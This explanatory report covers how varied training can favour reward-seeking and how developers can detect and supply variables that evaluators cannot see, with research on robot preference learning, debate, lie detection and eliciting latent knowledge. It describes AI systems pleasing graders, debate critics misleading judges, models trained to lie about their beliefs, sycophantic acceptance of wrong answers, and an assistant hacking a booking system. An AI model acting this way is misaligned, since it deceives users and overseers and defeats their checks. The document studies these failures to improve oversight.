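A simplified calculation shows how variety in training environments could favor reward-seeking. Suppose training lasts 1,000 episodes, and each episode in which a strategy would succeed multiplies its weight by 1.01. A habit that works in only one environment starts out 10,000 times as likely as reward-seeking, which works everywhere. If all the episodes come from that environment, both weights grow equally and the habit stays 10,000 times as likely. If the episodes come equally from 20 environments, each with its own habit, each habit's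 weight grows in only 50 episodes, while reward-seeking's grows in all 1,000. Reward-seeking then finishes ahead of every habit, by about 1.3 to 1. Greater variety can also make up for a lower initial probability of reward-seeking in the model in *Physics of RL*.

Apollo Research reports that its framework holds in tests on several training pipelines. These results support its account of how traits spread, but they don't establish that variety caused the trend in o3. Doing what the user asks also works across environments, so variety should favour it over narrow habits too. If doing what the user asks always earned the same reward as pleasing the grader, the ratio between the two in the calculation above would stay the same. But if the grader could not see a flaw in one episode in 50, and only pleasing the grader succeeded in that episode, the ratio would shift by 22% in favour of pleasing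 the grader over 1,000 episodes, and by a factor of more than 400 million over 100,000 episodes.

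## How can a missing variable be detected and supplied?

Developers who know that a grader can't see a certain flaw can look for a way to show it to the grader. But a missing variable often goes unnoticed, because the learner can fit people's choices using the variables it has.

### When no explanation fits

A robot can sometimes detect that it has no good explanation for what a person is doing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee while a person demonstrates or corrects its path. The robot represents the person's objective as a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's distance from the table or from a laptop. If the person wants to keep coffee off their clothes but the robot has no feature for its distance from people, ordinary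 learning would still change the weights on the table and laptop features to fit what the person did.

The method that Bobu and colleagues propose also estimates how well any set of weights can explain the person's behaviour. When someone guides the arm along a path x, it assumes that costly paths are less likely:

$$P(x \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta\, C_\theta(x)}$$

Here θ is the set of weights and C is the cost of the path under those weights. The number β is the robot's situational confidence. If β is high, people nearly always choose the cheapest path. If it is zero, every path is equally likely whatever the weights. The robot starts with a belief b about which combinations of θ and β are probable, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

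$$b'(\theta, \beta) \propto P(x \mid \theta, \beta)\, b(\theta, \beta)$$

If the path scores well under some set of weights, the belief moves towards those weights and a high β. If it scores badly under all weights, a low β explains it best. All weights then fit about equally well, so the robot learns little about them. The overall size of the weights must be fixed, because doubling them and halving β would give the same predictions.

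This calculation is too slow when someone pushes a moving arm, so the researchers use a shortcut based on effort. The robot works out the smallest push u* that would have changed the features it knows about as much as the actual push u did. It then estimates

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is how much people mind the effort. Suppose the robot knows only about the cup's height, and a person pushes with a force of 3 downwards and 4 sideways. A push of 3 straight down would have had the same effect on height. With k = 2 and λ = 1, confidence is 2/(2 × (25 − 9)), or about 0.06. If the sideways force had been only 0.5, confidence would have been 4.

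The researchers used pushes whose purpose they knew to work out how to convert this estimate into a probability p that the robot's features explain the push. The robot multiplies its usual change in the weights by p, so it ignores a push that its features can't explain at all.

The method stops the robot from learning something false, but does not teach it what the person wanted. Twelve people tested the method in four tasks. In the two tasks where they had to correct a feature the robot lacked, its path ended up significantly closer to the intended one than with ordinary learning. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did about equally well. Participants reported fewer unwanted changes with the new method, but did not rate the robot as significantly better at understanding or completing the task.

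This method can also fail to detect a missing variable. In another test, people guided the cup away from their own bodies, and the robot again had no feature for this. Some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop, and from one such path the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The spurious correlation between avoiding the body and avoiding the laptop hid the missing variable. Other people's paths ignored the laptop, and the robot was less confident when it considered all 12 paths. A more flexible model needs many more paths that break the correlation, because it can fit any one path in more ways. A large neural network may be able to fit almost any data, so a good fit is weak evidence that no variable is missing.

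Low confidence can also mislead, because the robot may have the right features but the wrong model of the person. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the lowest-cost path went straight down and then stayed just above the surface. A single natural demonstration therefore looked like a poor attempt, although the robot identified the right feature after all 12 demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues' method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a mistaken assumption about how people act.

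### Has the feature gone missing, or has the laptop moved?

A robot may also fail to explain a push because it learned the right feature in only one setting. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a test for this. Their simulated robot learned two features on a table with a laptop in the centre and a vase in a corner. It did not know which feature belonged to which object. The researchers then moved the laptop, and a person pushed the arm away from its new position. The test has four steps:

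1. The robot checks whether its features explain the push as they stand. If they do, it adjusts their weights as usual.
2. If they don't, it measures how far the laptop has moved. It shifts both its original path and the corrected path by that distance, so that they pass the laptop's old position.
3. It calculates how well each feature would explain the push there.
4. If a feature explains the shifted push, the robot transfers that feature to the laptop's new position. If none does, it asks the person to demonstrate a new one.

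At the new position, both features were 0 on both paths, so neither could explain the push. After the shift, the laptop feature fell from 20.13 on the original path to 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase feature stayed at 0. The push had reduced the penalty for being near the laptop, so the robot transferred the laptop feature. This is a form of data augmentation, because the robot reuses what it learned at the old position as examples for the new one.

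A robot that treated every unexplained push as a sign of a missing feature would have learned a second laptop feature. Lourenço and colleagues warn that the list of features could grow without limit and create new spurious correlations. For example, a feature that is randomly present in one of two options matches a person's choice half the time, so it matches ten choices in a row with probability 1/1,024. With 1,000 such features, the chance that at least one matches all ten is 62%. Extra features also make it easier for the robot to explain a push wrongly, which weakens the confidence test.

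The evidence for the diagnosis is one simulated example, in which the feature was present. The researchers describe what to do when a feature is absent but did not test that procedure. They also assume that people correct one feature at a time, and they leave open how to recognise a feature that the robot learned wrongly from too little data.

### Teaching what to look for

When a feature really is absent, a person can sometimes supply it directly, as the researchers did when they gave the scratching robot an input called "scratched". When people can't put the feature into words or code, the method in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lets them teach it by ranking videos. In one of the paper's tasks, a robot picks up a bag of chips by squeezing the middle, but its user wants it to hold the edges so that the chips stay whole.

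The user ranks sets of three videos from best to worst. Training then adjusts the network that processes the robot's camera images so that it represents the best video as more similar to the second-best than to the worst. This makes the representation more sensitive to differences that matter to the user than to differences in, say, the background. The reward for a new attempt is how closely its representation matches that of a preferred video. With 20 rankings from people, the researchers could generate many artificial ones and retrain the robot to pick up the bag by its edges. They report that the method needs a fifth as much human preference data, which is useful because collecting 200 rankings for one task takes about a day.

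The rankings improve the learner's ability to use its input, but the camera records no more than before. The robot therefore could not learn from rankings to recognise chips that had already broken inside an opaque bag; it would need another sensor. It can also learn the wrong feature from the rankings if, for example, every careful grasp in the videos is also slow.

### A few careful labels among many cheap ones

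Some variables are observable but take a lot of work to check. An expert could read everything an AI agent did during a task, but most evaluators have time only for its summary. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a budget between cheap, unreliable labels and costly, correct ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to classify answers, first on the cheap labels and then on the costly ones. Each costly label cost ten times as much as a cheap one.

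| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% | 60% |
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

With a budget of 257, making 90% of the labels cheap ones buys roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 costly ones, so about half the money goes to each kind. Cheap labels help at first because they are right more often than not and the model already has some knowledge of the task. Once the model has learned what it can from them, buying more helps little.

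The cheap labels came from a much smaller language model rather than from people who saw only part of what happened. People who all lack the same fact may make more similar mistakes, which could change the best division of the budget. Suppose evaluators rate 10,000 of an agent's runs from summaries, and experts inspect the full records of 400 chosen at random. If the difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of one point, the experts can estimate the average overrating to within about 0.1 points. But if the agent does something harmful in one run out of 1,000, there is a 67% chance that none of the 400 includes it. The inspected runs should also come from the policy in training, because a fixed set of answers can't show how optimisation will change that policy.

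Full inspection gives the experts more information about those 400 runs and the learner better labels. But it adds nothing to the learner's inputs, so a reward model that can't check citations still could not detect a false one in a new answer.

### Can a critic help the evaluator?

An evaluator who would never find a flaw alone may recognise it once someone points it out. In debate training, one AI system proposes an answer, another argues against it, and a judge decides. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google language model in both roles on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each answer. If six votes were in favour, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

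Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak for much longer. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an exact answer checker supplied the reward, so the critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using the judge instead of the checker. The stability may matter more than the higher peak, because developers without an answer checker cannot tell when to stop training.

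The critic can also learn to mislead the judge. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also makes complicated flaws harder to explain. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined when a critic helps a judge. They tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming and logic puzzles, without training them. In three pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the other two, the critic made no significant difference. In those pairs, it was no better than the judge at telling right answers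 from wrong ones, and the judge checked answers for itself less often after receiving a criticism. A single criticism was as useful as a longer exchange.

In both experiments, the judge could read the whole problem and the proposed answer but lacked the ability to find the mistake. Elasky and colleagues note that earlier studies found clearer benefits when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see, and that this advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too. Debate can therefore supply a missing variable if one of the debaters has access to it. For example, a critic could tell the user that the assistant had hacked the restaurant's booking system if it read the assistant's commands, but not if it saw only the booking.

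The most recent evidence on people is encouraging but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange between AI systems and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while advice from a single AI system that argued for one of the statements left it about the same. The debates corrected many mistaken beliefs but left people only slightly more accurate than guessing, which would give 50%. Taking a weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

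Debate helped AI judges less consistently. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, found that AI judges given the profiles of particular people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Whether an AI judge can stand in for a person seems to depend on the model and the topic.

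### Asking the system what it knows

Sometimes the system in training already has the missing information. The booking assistant, for example, had a record of its own commands. Getting a system to report such information honestly is called eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the person who asks.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an answer as honest if it is the one to which the system assigns the highest probability, given what it has observed. They prove that rewarding correct answers can't guarantee honesty. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or faulty and never makes a mistake during training. A system that reports what it believes and a system that predicts the engineer's verdict then earn the same reward. Their answers differ only after training, on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer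 to notice. If the training method doesn't favor one system over another that performs equally well in training, it may produce either one.

If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, a system gets more reward by predicting the engineer's verdict than by being honest, so a system that maximizes reward in every situation must predict the verdict.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often training would produce a dishonest system. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine more than behaviour. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested several lie detectors, some of which use a model's internal activity or the probabilities it gives to possible replies. To be sure that the test cases were lies, the researchers trained 13 models whose answers contradicted beliefs revealed in their written reasoning. One was trained to believe that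 its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when it translated the user's sentences into French, but when asked, it said it didn't know the user's gender.

The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and honest answers that a detector classifies correctly. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity or reply probabilities | 0.81–0.85 | 0.50–0.65 |
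| A second model that reads the written reasoning | not compared here | 0.82 |

Reading the reasoning worked best partly because the researchers had selected models that stated their beliefs there, and it would not help with a model that did not state its beliefs. Even 0.82 is too low for many purposes. If a detector classified 82% of both lies and honest answers correctly, and one answer in 100 were a lie, only about 4% of the answers it flagged would be lies.

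A different approach gives the system information about its evaluator. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, trained a small language model to say whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. Each prompt stated how suggestible an imagined evaluator was. Correcting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the evaluator's suggestibility. After training, the researchers told the model that its evaluator was not suggestible at all, a case that had not appeared in training.

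The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without this information. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions so that they no longer matched the rewards, the model accepted 47.6%, so the extra text alone did not help. But three of the nine training runs failed, and the task was very simple. The method also requires that developers know how unreliable each judgment is and that the model can already work out the right answer, conditions that are often not met in practice.

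### Acting while the variable stays hidden

Some missing variables cannot be obtained, and several objectives may then fit everything people have said and done. In the CUDA example, several objectives fit even when the learner knew exactly what the evaluator believed. A system can keep all the compatible objectives and choose an action that does reasonably well under each.

Suppose a robot has to carry an open cup past a person and a laptop, and can't tell which of them its user wants to protect. It has three routes:

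| Route | Value if the laptop matters | Value if the person's clothes matter |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the person | 10 | 0 |
| Over the laptop | 0 | 10 |
| The long way round | 7 | 7 |

If both objectives are equally likely, the long way round has the highest average value, 7 compared with 5. That is 3 points less than the user would get from a robot that knows which objective is right. If the laptop is 90% likely to be what matters, passing close to the person averages 9. A robot that prepares for the worst would still take the long way, giving up 2 points on average to avoid a 10% chance of getting nothing. The loss can be much larger, as in the game with the invisible coin.

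Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot choose the action with the lowest expected cost under its current belief, possibly giving more weight to objectives in which it has high confidence. A full plan would also account for what the robot could learn from future corrections, but computing one is impractical for large problems. Any such calculation includes only the objectives on the list. If the long, cautious route takes the coffee over a white carpet, and none of those objectives covers the carpet, that route may be the worst of the three.

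The robot can also ask the user. At even odds, a question is worthwhile if the burden of answering it is less than 3 points. When one possibility is 90% likely, the answer is worth only 1 point more than the best guess. Bobu and colleagues propose that a robot working with someone should stop and ask when its confidence is low under every set of weights. If developers set the threshold too high, the robot will keep interrupting, and if they set it too low, it will act on wrong explanations. The user must also know the answer, which a patient asked to choose between two treatments may not. For a robot that receives only occasional corrections, Bobu and colleagues suggest ignoring those it can't explain. This keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but the person may have to make the same correction every day.

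Developers can instead narrow the task until the hidden variable matters less. A robot that carries only cups with lids can take the short route whichever objective is right, but someone else has to carry the open ones. A booking assistant that can use only a restaurant's public booking form can't change another customer's reservation, but it also can't telephone a restaurant that has no form.
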